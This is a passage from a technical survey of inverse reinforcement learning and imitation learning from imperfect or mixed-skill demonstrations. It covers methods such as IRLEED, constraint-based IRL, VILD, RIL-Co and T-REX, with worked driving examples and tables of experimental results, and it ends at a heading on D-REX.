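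Suppose two people supply equal amounts of data and have expertise levels of 90% and 10%. The probability that a pair came from the first person is 90% if the pair is optimal and 10% if it is suboptimal, so knowing who supplied a pair is strong evidence of its quality. If the levels are 15% and 5%, the probabilities are 75% and 47%, and the evidence is much weaker.

Even a strong clue cannot show which of the two behaviours is good, because swapping them and replacing each expertise level with its complement fits the data equally well. Pan and colleagues resolve this by asking an expert to check a few pairs. They used five pairs in the main experiments, but one worked about as well.

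The tests used simulated robots and six demonstrators who contributed 5,000 pairs each. When expertise ranged from 10% to 90%, the classifier labelled over 99% of the pairs correctly. A policy trained with the resulting scores as its reward earned 6,085 on a four-legged robot. ILEED, an earlier relative of IRLEED that copies actions directly, earned 1,428, and a standard adversarial imitation method trained on the pooled data earned 1,387.

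When expertise ranged only from 5% to 15%, the errors in the estimated levels grew to between 0.03 and 0.13, about as large as the levels themselves. Pan and colleagues report precision for four robots, and on two of them about half or more of the pairs labelled optimal were not optimal. Further training, with the robot's own attempts as examples of poor behaviour, raised precision to between 88% and 100%. The assumption of one shared suboptimal policy held in these tests because of how they were built. Real novices make different mistakes from one another, and Pan and colleagues did not test how much that matters.

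### Constraints in place of votes

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) assumes that one demonstrator is optimal and that the analyst knows an upper bound on how far each of the others falls short. A novice's choice of an action is then evidence about how much worse than optimal that action can be, rather than evidence that it is optimal.

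In the simplest example, the optimal expert always chooses action A and a second demonstrator always chooses B. The expert's behaviour implies only that the reward of A is at least that of B, so with rewards between 0 and 1, the gap could be anything from 0 to 1. If the second demonstrator loses at most 0.2 by choosing B, the gap must lie between 0 and 0.2. The feasible reward set shrinks most when the second demonstrator behaves very differently from the expert but performs almost as well, and it does not shrink at all when the two behave identically.

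The constraint is weaker for actions that a demonstrator rarely takes. If a demonstrator visits a situation once and chooses B 10% of the time, a total loss of at most 0.2 still allows a loss of up to 2 from B itself. Rare actions also require more data. Poiani and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows in inverse proportion to how often the suboptimal demonstrators take their actions. The extra demonstrators narrow the set of possible rewards, but estimating this smaller set reliably is never easier than estimating the set for a single expert.

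Kim and colleagues remove the optimal expert. Their method requires only a declared bound εₖ for each demonstrator k, and it keeps every reward r that satisfies

best possible return under r − return of demonstrator k under r ≤ εₖ

for all the demonstrators at once. A linear program can handle these constraints. It introduces an unknown value v(s) for each state, requires v(s) to be at least r(s, a) + γ times the expected value of the next state for every action, and uses v to bound the best possible return. Everything is then linear in r and v. To fix the scale, Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1.

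Because the method intersects the constraints, a demonstrator's influence no longer depends on how many others behave the same way. Suppose the true gap between the highway and the frontage road is 0.5 on this new scale. The skilled driver, who takes the frontage road on 10% of trips, loses 0.05 per trip on average, and the novice, who takes it on 70%, loses 0.35. With exactly these bounds, the gap g must satisfy

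0.1g ≤ 0.05 and 0.7g ≤ 0.35 if g is positive, and 0.9|g| ≤ 0.05 if g is negative.

The feasible gaps run from −0.06 to 0.5. Adding more novices with the same habits and bound doesn't change this range, and adding more trips only makes the percentages more precise. For MaxEnt IRL, by contrast, Kim and colleagues prove that enough bad demonstrators can always outweigh a nearly optimal one, even if the analyst assigns the bad ones a lower precision in advance. They construct a similar failure for ranking-based methods.

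The analyst still has to choose one reward from the feasible set. Kim and colleagues choose the one that maximises the difference between the average demonstrator's return and that of a baseline policy known to be much worse. The average demonstrator therefore influences only the choice within that set. With one skilled driver and three novices, the average share of highway trips is 45%. If the baseline always takes the frontage road, the rule selects a gap of 0.5, which is correct. If the baseline chooses at random, it takes the highway more often than the average demonstrator, and the rule selects −0.06. That baseline violates the requirement that it be worse than the demonstrators. The constraints keep the error small, but the selected gap has the wrong sign.

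### Shortcuts and arithmetic tools

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that transport the agent to another square. Each demonstrator knew some of the portals and otherwise walked to the goal as if the portals did not exist. The researchers recorded 100 trajectories per demonstrator, set every bound to 0.1 and averaged the results over 20 random maps. They measured how far the truly optimal policy falls short of the best return under the inferred reward:

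| What each demonstrator knows | Method | Error with 1 demonstrator | Error with 20 demonstrators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One portal each, all different | Constraints | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each, all different | MaxEnt IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| One more portal than the last | Constraints | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One more portal than the last | MaxEnt IRL | 0.594 | 0.330 |

The upper half of the table is more informative because none of its demonstrators is close to optimal. With 20 specialists, only one uses any particular portal, and the other 19 ignore it. A method that treats frequency as evidence of reward will therefore assign the portals low reward. Each added demonstrator provides one example of using a helpful shortcut, but also another example of ignoring each of the others. The constraints avoid this problem by excluding any reward that makes using a portal a serious mistake,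 since that portal's one user would then fall too far below the best return, whatever the other 19 do.

This error measure evaluates policies under the inferred reward, whereas policy regret evaluates a policy trained on the inferred reward under the true one. A constant reward would have an error of 0, because every policy is optimal under it. The selection rule excludes constant rewards, but a policy trained on an inferred reward with low error could still miss some shortcuts. The experiment also does not compare the constraints with IRLEED, which estimates a precision and a bias for each person. The MaxEnt model in the test used the same fixed precision for everyone.

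The second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model. Each task was an arithmetic question that required one to five chained calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Five simulated demonstrators each knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of any other. Kim and colleagues trained the model on 2,000 tasks to score answers, then tested whether it scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name.

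Over ten runs and all numbers of demonstrators, the constraint method preferred the correct answer 70.2% of the time. MaxEnt IRL did so 32.3% of the time, below the 50% that Kim and colleagues assign to a constant reward. The constraint method's win rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five.

Some of this advantage may come from the baseline rather than the constraints. The baseline answer in this experiment consisted entirely of placeholders. On a line that needs multiplication, one of the five demonstrators writes the right tool and four write the placeholder "unknown", so the demonstrators average 0.2 for the right tool and 0.8 for the placeholder. Subtracting the baseline leaves +0.2 for the right tool and −0.2 for the placeholder, so the selection rule favours the right tool even without the constraints. MaxEnt IRL received only the demonstrations, and the results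 do not separate the effect of the baseline from that of the constraints.

### When a declared bound is wrong

The two drivers show what a wrong bound does to the feasible set. The true gap is again 0.5:

| Declared bounds | Skilled driver | Novice | Feasible gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twice the true loss | 0.10 | 0.70 | −0.11 to 1 |
| Correct | 0.05 | 0.35 | −0.06 to 0.5 |
| One-fifth of the true loss | 0.01 | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.1 |
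| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 only |

Bounds that are too loose keep the true reward in the set but admit more wrong ones, while bounds that are too strict exclude the true reward and push the inferred gap towards zero. If the analyst declares both drivers optimal although they choose differently, the inferred reward has to assign equal value to their choices. On the portal grid, the same mistake would produce a reward that assigns equal value to using a portal and walking past it whenever some demonstrators do each.

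A strict bound can also reverse a preference if the dataset has no demonstrator with better judgement. If the only demonstrator always takes the frontage road and the analyst treats that person as optimal, every feasible reward makes the frontage road at least as good as the highway.

The linear program remains feasible however wrong the bounds are, because a constant reward satisfies every constraint. Infeasibility therefore cannot be used to detect bad bounds. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with mild bounds and tightening them gradually while monitoring constraint violations and performance on validation data. This makes sense if the analyst has an independent way of judging performance. Validation data from the same novices could lead the analyst to choose bounds that are too strict.

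### Differences that are not about skill

People can also act differently because their circumstances differ. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider noisily rational experts who share one reward but act in different environments or have different discount factors. These differences can help identify the reward. In the café example, a change to the rewards that makes no difference to a traveller with a discount factor of 0.99 makes the detour more attractive to one with a factor of 0.98, so observing both rules that change out.

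With a single expert, one number per state, the potential Φ(s), is undetermined. Two experts give 2|S| unknowns for |S| states, but their shared reward links these unknowns through linear equations. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1. No number of experts is enough to identify the reward if part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of the rest of the state and the experts' actions. The analyst must also know each expert's environment and discount factor, and mistakes about these are among the most damaging misspecifications.

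Demonstrators can also differ in preference rather than skill. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) studies experts who all perform a task well but do it in different ways. Pooling their demonstrations under a single "optimal" label creates a spurious correlation. If most of the experts prefer the left-hand path, for example, being on the left predicts the label, and the inferred reward function rewards being on the left as if that were part of the goal. The error may go unnoticed until something blocks the left-hand path.

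Their remedy keeps the experts separate and adds a penalty for each one, equal to the squared length of

demonstrated feature counts − predicted feature counts,

calculated on that expert's data alone. A neural network learns the features, and the penalty pushes it towards features for which one set of weights suits every expert. Reaching the goal is such a feature, while a liking for the left-hand path is not.

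In a gridworld test by Ovinnikov and colleagues, three groups of experts took different paths from one corner to the opposite one. The groups had very unequal numbers of trajectories, reported as 40, 10 and 1 in one place and 400, 25 and 3 in another. MaxEnt IRL overfitted the recorded paths and partly failed to produce a meaningful reward. With the penalty, the reward rose towards the goal along all three routes. Ovinnikov and colleagues compared the reward maps visually and did not measure their distance from the true reward. The algorithm also averages each group's data separately, so a group with one trajectory counts as much as a group with 40, and some of the improvement may come from this rebalancing.

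The second test used simulated walking robots. Ovinnikov and colleagues added noise to 10 expert trajectories per robot to make them more varied, inferred rewards with adversarial IRL, and trained new policies from scratch after altering the robots' body mass. They compared the invariance penalty with a standard penalty that only makes the reward smoother:

| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
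| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2d | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

Measured by average true return, the invariance penalty did best on four of the five robots, but the smoothness penalty worked about as well on Hopper and HalfCheetah. The results also varied widely between runs; for the Ant, the average was 1,880 and the standard deviation was 935. Ovinnikov and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty separately for each robot, and they call this need for tuning the method's main limitation.

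The penalty had little effect on the policies that adversarial IRL trained alongside the rewards. It helped only when new policies were trained on the inferred reward under altered physics. The same retraining test revealed the faults in the maze rewards of Gleave and colleagues.

Invariance handles unequal skill poorly because it assumes that every group is close to optimal. If the skilled driver prefers the highway and the novice wrongly avoids it, no single weight on the highway suits both, and the penalty encourages the network to drop that feature. The inferred reward would then favor neither road, even though the skilled driver was right. IRLEED would treat the disagreement as two biases around a shared reward, and Kim and colleagues' constraints would treat it as two different losses. The recorded trips fit all of these interpretations, so the analyst needs outside evidence about whether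 the drivers differ in taste or in skill.

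## Demonstrations with confidence scores: reweighting simulated robot data

Raters can supply some of this outside evidence by giving confidence scores to some of the recorded state-action pairs, an approach Wu and colleagues introduced in 2019. A confidence score is the probability that a pair came from an optimal policy. It can be the share of several raters who call the pair optimal, or one rater's estimate on a scale from 0 to 1.

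### From a score to a weight

Let p(x) be the share of the data made up of the pair x, r(x) the pair's confidence score, and α the share of all pairs that came from the optimal policy. A fraction r(x)p(x) of the data is both x and optimal, so by Bayes' rule the optimal policy alone would produce x with frequency

p_opt(x) = r(x) p(x) / α.

Giving each pair a weight of r(x)/α therefore makes the mixed data resemble optimal behaviour. The average score serves as an estimate of α.

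Suppose the skilled driver and the novice each record 50 trips, and the skilled driver's habits count as optimal. The skilled driver makes 45 of the 60 highway trips and 5 of the 40 frontage-road trips, which gives these scores and weights:

| Road | Share of trips | Correct score | Weight | Weighted share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highway | 60% | 0.75 | 1.5 | 90% |
| Frontage road | 40% | 0.125 | 0.25 | 10% |

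MaxEnt IRL infers a gap of 2.20 on the weighted trips, compared with 0.41 without weights. The weights also work if the novice records three-quarters of the trips, because the correct scores then fall to 0.50 and 0.05 and α falls to 0.25. Weights that correct for rarity depend on how often something occurs, not on who did it well.

Raters may find trips hard to score correctly, because the score should reflect who probably made the trip, not whether the trip was good. If a rater gives every highway trip a 1 and every frontage-road trip a 0, the frontage road disappears from the weighted data and the inferred gap becomes infinite.

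### Two methods for partly scored data

Wu and colleagues built both their methods on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, a classifier learns to separate demonstrated state-action pairs from pairs generated by the current policy. The policy receives a higher reward for pairs that the classifier rates as more likely to be demonstrated. Training alternates between the classifier and the policy until the classifier can no longer tell the policy's pairs from the demonstrated ones. Trained on the two drivers' unweighted trips, GAIL would learn to take the highway 60% of the time.

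The first method, two-step importance weighting imitation learning (2IWIL), begins by training a second classifier to predict the missing scores. For a pair with score r, the training loss is

r × (loss if optimal) + (1 − r) × (loss if not optimal),

which equals

(loss if not optimal) + r × (loss if optimal − loss if not optimal).

The first term of the second version does not contain r, so unscored pairs can help estimate it, which makes the fit less variable. 2IWIL then runs GAIL, weighting each demonstrated pair by its given or predicted score divided by α. Errors in the predicted scores carry over into the weights.

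The second method, IC-GAIL, avoids this problem by not predicting scores at all. It leaves the demonstrations mixed and blends the policy's own behaviour with non-optimal behaviour in the proportions α and 1 − α. Scored pairs with weights of (1 − r)/(1 − α) represent the non-optimal part. The policy trains until the blend matches the demonstrations. In the driving example, the non-optimal part takes the highway 30% of the time, so a policy that takes it with probability h matches the data when

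0.5h + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6,

which gives the skilled driver's 90%.

When α is small, the policy makes up little of the blend and its reward is nearly constant, so it learns slowly. Wu and colleagues therefore set the policy's share to at least 0.7, which biases the result. In the driving example, a share of 0.7 lowers the solution for h from 90% to 73%.

### Simulated robots and simulated raters

The tests used five simulated robots. For each robot, an optimal policy and two policies from earlier in training supplied equal amounts of data, so a third of the pairs were optimal. A classifier trained beforehand on the demonstration data scored a random 20% of the pairs, so no human raters were involved. The datasets ranged from 2,500 pairs for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, to 20 for Hopper, only four of which had scores.

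Both methods earned much higher returns than GAIL trained on the same demonstrations without scores, and IC-GAIL came close to the optimal policy on four of the five robots. IC-GAIL learned more slowly than 2IWIL, which matters if trials on the robot are expensive. When Wu and colleagues used only the scored pairs, weighting improved GAIL on every robot, but weighted GAIL reached only about 0.2 on the two-legged Walker2d, on a scale from 0 for a random policy to 1 for the optimal one. 2IWIL and IC-GAIL both improved with more unscored data.

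Wu and colleagues imitated careless raters by adding normally distributed errors to the scores for Ant, a four-legged robot. They found that both methods held up well with standard deviations of up to 0.2 and concluded that the methods can cope with human raters, but the test covers only a mild kind of error. The scores enter the loss linearly, so errors with a mean of zero cancel out over many pairs. Ant had 120 scored pairs, so errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 typically move the average score by about 0.02. With Hopper's four scores, they would typically move it by 0.1.

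A bias shared by all raters does not cancel out. If raters add 0.2 to every score in the driving example, the weighted share of highway trips falls to 81% and the inferred gap to 1.48, no matter how many trips they score.

Wu and colleagues measured only the return of the policies. GAIL's reward would be a poor estimate of the true reward even after successful training, because the classifier then gives every state-action pair a probability of one half, which makes the reward the same everywhere. To infer a reward, an analyst could use the same weights in MaxEnt IRL or adversarial IRL (AIRL). Wu and colleagues suggest that their methods extend easily to AIRL, but did not test this.

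### Estimating each demonstrator's noise

*VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019) replaces the scores with an assumption about how people err. In its model, every demonstrator intends to take an optimal action but executes it with normally distributed noise, the size of which varies from person to person. VILD estimates each person's noise level together with a shared reward. IRLEED also estimates each person's precision, but it allows for systematic biases.

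The estimated noise level determines how closely VILD follows a recorded action. Suppose the current reward for a steering angle a is −(a − 10)²/8, which is highest at 10 degrees, and a demonstrator steers 20 degrees. The best guess of the intended angle is 18 degrees if the demonstrator's noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree, and 12 degrees if the standard deviation is 4 degrees. VILD uses these guesses to update the reward, so an imprecise demonstrator's actions affect the reward less.

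VILD also samples precise demonstrators more often. A correction weight compensates for the oversampling, but the weight cannot exceed 1. As a result, precise demonstrators keep their original influence and imprecise ones lose some of theirs. The tests used ten simulated demonstrators with different levels of normally distributed noise, and the figures are average returns:

| Robot | VILD with reweighting | VILD without reweighting | MaxEnt IRL | AIRL |
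| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 4,559 | 1,848 | 1,192 | 341 |
| Ant | 3,719 | 1,426 | 731 | 1,417 |
| Walker2d | 3,470 | 2,132 | 1,795 | 1,534 |
| Humanoid | 3,781 | 4,840 | 3,038 | 4,274 |

On the first three robots, reweighting accounts for most of VILD's advantage. On Ant, VILD without reweighting did no better than AIRL. On Humanoid, reweighting lowered the score, and Tangkaratt and colleagues suspect that the bias it introduces caused the drop. VILD ranked the demonstrators' skill accurately and estimated their noise levels well, except for the least skilled. VILD, MaxEnt IRL and AIRL all infer an explicit reward, but the study did not compare these rewards with the true reward.

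VILD's weakness is its assumption about the noise. In a later test with demonstrations from half-trained policies, it performed poorly even when only about 10% of the data were bad. A half-trained policy can make the same mistake every time, and VILD may rate its demonstrations as skilled because they are consistent. When the bad demonstrations instead had normally distributed noise, VILD did well with 43% bad data.

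### A loss that tolerates wrong labels

That later test comes from Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*. They treat the problem as label noise, since GAIL's classifier labels every demonstration as "expert" and some of these labels are wrong. Their method, RIL-Co, uses a symmetric loss, for which

ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = constant,

where z is the classifier's output. A wrong label replaces ℓ(z) with ℓ(−z), which under a symmetric loss is the constant minus ℓ(z). Each wrong label therefore cancels a correct one for the same kind of behaviour. As long as correct labels are in the majority, the errors shrink the differences in average loss between classifiers but leave the same classifier with the lowest loss. GAIL's usual logistic loss lacks this property. Its sum is 1.39 at z = 0 but 5.01 at z = 5, so mislabelled examples also penalise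 confident outputs.

A symmetric loss is not enough on its own, because the policy's behaviour changes during training. As the policy improves, GAIL has to separate flawed demonstrations from increasingly expert behaviour. RIL-Co instead compares the demonstrations with a set in which half the weight goes to the policy's own behaviour and half to demonstrations already classified as bad. Let α be the share of expert behaviour in the demonstrations and κ its share in the policy's behaviour. If the demonstrations classified as bad really are bad, the average loss satisfies

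noisy loss = (α − κ/2) × loss with correct labels + constant.

As κ approaches 1, the multiplier stays positive only if at least half of the demonstrations are expert. With 10% expert data, it becomes negative once κ exceeds 0.2, and the classifier then learns to prefer bad behaviour. Giving more weight to the demonstrations classified as bad would relax this limit but make the method depend more on its own classifications.

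A classifier trained on its own classifications can become increasingly confident in its mistakes. RIL-Co therefore splits the demonstrations between two classifiers, and each picks out the bad examples for the other.

Tangkaratt and colleagues tested RIL-Co on four simulated robots, using 10,000 expert pairs and up to 7,500 pairs from half-trained policies. RIL-Co earned the highest returns at nominal noise rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, although ordinary GAIL tended to do better with clean data. RIL-Co performed worse when they replaced its symmetric loss with the logistic loss or used a single classifier. GAIL with one of the symmetric losses did badly on Walker2d and Ant even without noise, perhaps because that loss has no lower bound and can push the classifier's outputs to extremes. They measured only policy returns and discarded the classifier after training.

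### When most of the data are bad

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, also avoid using confidence scores, which they consider hard and expensive to collect. Their method, WGAIL, estimates weights during adversarial training. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) gives the formula for these weights, which combines the classifier's output with the current policy's probability of the action.

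Pan and colleagues tested RIL-Co and WGAIL with half and with nine-tenths of the data suboptimal. They compared both with their own method, LEOS-IL, which infers quality from who supplied each pair. The last column gives the return of GAIL trained on the optimal pairs alone:

| Robot | Bad data | GAIL | WGAIL | RIL-Co | LEOS-IL | GAIL, optimal pairs only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
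| Ant | 50% | 1,387 | 1,744 | 102 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah | 50% | 3,036 | 4,336 | 1,632 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer | 50% | 77 | 116 | 29 | 305 | 294 |
| Walker2d | 50% | 949 | 665 | 1,187 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
| Ant | 90% | 1,440 | 972 | 2 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 90% | 3,163 | 3,976 | 964 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 90% | 37 | 49 | 45 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker2d | 90% | 738 | 704 | 1,140 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

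With half of the data bad, RIL-Co did worse than ordinary GAIL on three of the four robots. Its guarantee holds only below that proportion. WGAIL did better than GAIL on most of the robots with 50% bad data, but on only two with 90%. Pan and colleagues attribute WGAIL's trouble to its need for a nearly optimal classifier early in training.

In 2026, Pan and colleagues tested LEOS-IL on data in which only a tenth of the pairs were optimal. It still earned roughly 80% or more of the return of GAIL trained on optimal pairs alone, and an expert checked just five of the 30,000 pairs. In 2019, Wu and colleagues needed confidence scores for a fifth of a dataset in which a third of the pairs were optimal. However, Pan and colleagues set the share of pairs that LEOS-IL selects as optimal to the true average in each test, which a user would have to guess. They also used the demonstrators' identities,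 which Wu and colleagues did not.

Newer methods do not always perform better when data are scarce. *Sample-efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) compared 2IWIL and RIL-Co with CAIL, a later confidence-based method, on small sets of imperfect demonstrations. CAIL did not outperform them on any benchmark, so the researchers combined their own method with 2IWIL.

LEOS-IL uses −ln(1 − f) as its reward, where f is the estimated probability that a pair is optimal. Pan and colleagues measured the policies' returns and how well f classifies pairs, but not how close this reward is to the true one. The two rewards can differ even if f is exact. In the driving example, f is 0.75 for the highway and 0.125 for the frontage road, so the roads' rewards differ by 1.25, while their true rewards differ by 2.20. If the novice also took the highway 90% of the time, f would be 0.5 for both roads and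 the difference would be zero, even though the skilled driver's preference would be the same. The score measures how well a behaviour distinguishes experts from novices, so it is more useful as a weight than as a reward.

### People operating a robot arm

In all of these experiments, computer policies generated the demonstrations. In *Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-based Inverse soft-Q Learning* (2024), Bu, Li and colleagues instead recorded people operating a simulated robot arm with a hand controller. They collected 30 trajectories in each of three groups, labelled Better, Worse and Failed.

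Their method, CIQL, scores each step by the angle between the arm's movement and a straight line to the target. Angles above a chosen "noise angle" score zero, and smaller angles receive graded scores. This requires no raters, but the analyst has to know where the target is. It also works only for parts of a task where the arm should move in a straight line, so it would penalise a sensible detour around an obstacle.

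CIQL adds these scores to IQ, the IRL method that represents reward and policy with one network. One version weights each step by its score, like 2IWIL, so steps with a score of zero have no influence. The other follows IC-GAIL and actively penalises low-scoring steps. Bu and colleagues also tested IQ on data from which they had simply deleted the zero-scored steps. With 30 trajectories in total and a noise angle of 60 degrees, the success rates in per cent were:

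| Recordings | IQ | Noisy steps deleted | Steps weighted | Noisy steps penalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better | 66.9 | 86.4 | 84.4 | 86.9 |
| Worse | 38.1 | 51.5 | 61.8 | 71.9 |
| Half Better, half Worse | 27.7 | 51.4 | 82.2 | 91.9 |

Without scores, IQ learned less from the mixture than from the Worse trajectories alone. Across the study's eight datasets, penalising noisy steps raised the success rate by an average of 40.3 percentage points, compared with 30.1 for weighting and 26.8 for deletion. But penalties are riskier when the scores are wrong. At a noise angle of 10 degrees, CIQL classified many useful movements as noise, and the weighted version outperformed the penalising one.

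Bu and colleagues also checked the inferred rewards by adding up the reward along each human trajectory and testing whether shorter trajectories, which they took to be better, scored higher. The penalising version matched this ordering more closely. This is only a partial check, because the comparison did not include the true reward.

The inferred reward is also not unique. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that adding any number to the long-run values of all actions in a state does not change the part of IQ's objective that fits the demonstrator's policy. It does change the reward by potential shaping, which can alter the total rewards of trajectories that differ in length or end in different states. Part of the difference in total reward between long and short trajectories could therefore come from the choice among equivalent rewards. The note suggests removing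 this freedom by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in every state.

### Weighting by what the robot can do

Some recent work weights demonstrations by whether the robot can carry them out. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) gives each step a weight of 1 if its estimated feasibility exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, and drops the whole episode if too many infeasible steps come in a row. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) reduces the influence of infeasible demonstrations without confidence labels or an explicit model of the robot's dynamics. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) deals instead with mistakes by end users and describes behaviour cloning with weights that a neural network learns from the demonstrations.

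These methods use the weights to train policies, but feasibility weights could mislead an analyst who wants to infer a reward instead. A person may reach for a high shelf that the robot cannot reach, but the movement still shows that the person wants the object there. If most infeasible movements are reaches for high shelves, dropping them also makes that goal rarer in the data.

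## Ranked Atari play: human and automatic rankings in place of the expert label

Weighting methods keep the "expert" label and estimate how much of the data it fits. A ranking records only which of two demonstrations is better, so it needs no expert label and can be correct even if everyone in the dataset is bad at the task. Suppose one driver takes the highway on 40% of trips and another on 20%, and the highway is truly the better road. MaxEnt IRL on their pooled trips fits a highway share of 30% and infers a reward gap of −0.85, which favours the frontage road. If the analyst knows that the first driver does better on average, and the choice of road is the only feature, only a positive gap can explain the ranking. A robot that always takes the higher-reward road will then outperform both drivers.

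### T-REX: a reward from ranked clips

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) builds on this idea with a method called Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX). A neural network assigns a reward to each observation, such as four consecutive Atari frames, without using the player's actions. For each training example, T-REX picks two demonstrations of different rank, cuts a clip of the same length from each, and adds up the network's rewards over each clip. It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss −ln P, where P is the probability of the recorded ranking under the usual logistic model of preferences, with β = 1. If the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration totals 2 and the other totals 1, the loss is 0.31. If the totals are reversed, it is 1.31. Once the reward is fitted, ordinary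 reinforcement learning trains a policy on it. Fitting the reward needs no simulator, whereas MaxEnt IRL has to recompute the predicted behaviour each time the reward changes.

Each clip takes its rank from the whole demonstration, so some labels are wrong, because a clip from the better demonstration can show worse play than a clip from the worse one. On most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues reduced these errors by starting the clip from the better demonstration no earlier than the clip from the worse one. Twelve demonstrations per game gave 66 pairs, from which they cut 6,000 pairs of clips.

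The demonstrations came from a program at different stages of its training, and the researchers ranked them by their true scores. They hid the score and the number of lives on the screen so that the network could not simply read them. In a second test, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched pairs of the same games and chose the better one. The table compares the resulting policies with the best demonstration:

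| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, correct ranking | Accuracy of workers' ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

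With the correct ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. These figures are for the best of three training runs, so a typical run would score lower. The Qbert score is also weak evidence about the quality of the inferred reward. The inferred rewards tracked the true scores poorly in that game, and the policy had found a repeatable way to earn points that no demonstration contained, making an enemy jump off the edge.

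Brown and colleagues also used recordings of novice human players, ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best novice at Qbert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It lost to the best novice at Ms Pacman and at Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored 0 and the novice scored 2,600. Those two games, like Hero, involve mazes and several competing objectives.

For simulated robots, the researchers tried a ranking that costs nothing. They sorted a learning program's attempts by the time it made them, on the assumption that later attempts are better. The figures are distances travelled, and the last column is for policies trained on the true reward:

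| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX, correct ranking | T-REX, time order | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 15.9 |
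| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 182.2 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 182.2 |

The time order worked about as well as the correct ranking in most rows. Ant was the exception to the good results. With 40 demonstrations, both rankings produced policies far worse than the best demonstration. The inferred reward for Ant also correlated less strongly with the true one. In all these tests, the policies received the simulator's penalty for large joint forces in addition to the inferred reward, but that penalty alone did not make the robots move forward.

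### What wrong rankings do to the reward

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX's robustness to ranking errors by repeatedly swapping neighbours in the ranking of the nine worst Hopper demonstrations. T-REX held up fairly well until about 15% of the pairs (about five of 36) were in the wrong order. These errors are mild because swapping neighbours mostly confuses demonstrations of similar quality.

Errors that are equally likely for every pair have a different effect. Suppose demonstration A is better than B, and B is better than C. If all the comparisons are correct and the three returns can take any value, larger gaps always improve the fit, so the gaps keep growing until training stops. If an annotator reverses a random 15% of the comparisons, the best fit has a gap of 1.25 between A and B and the same gap between B and C. The order is right, but B is placed exactly halfway between A and C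 even if it is nearly as good as A or nearly as bad as C. Uniform noise lacks the information that Skalse and colleagues found in noise that becomes rarer as the gap in returns grows.

The Mechanical Turk results suggest that the kind of labeling error matters as much as the number of errors. Six workers judged each pair, and the researchers used the most common answer, dropping ties and pairs where it was "Not Sure". In Beam Rider, 20 of the remaining 54 labels were wrong, yet T-REX did as well as with the correct ranking. In Enduro, 24 of 58 were wrong and the policy scored zero. In Pong, 80% of the labels were correct, but the policy still scored below the best demonstration. With one set of labels per game, chance could explain some of these differences, but label accuracy alone is a poor predictor of the result.

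### D-REX: ranking by added noise

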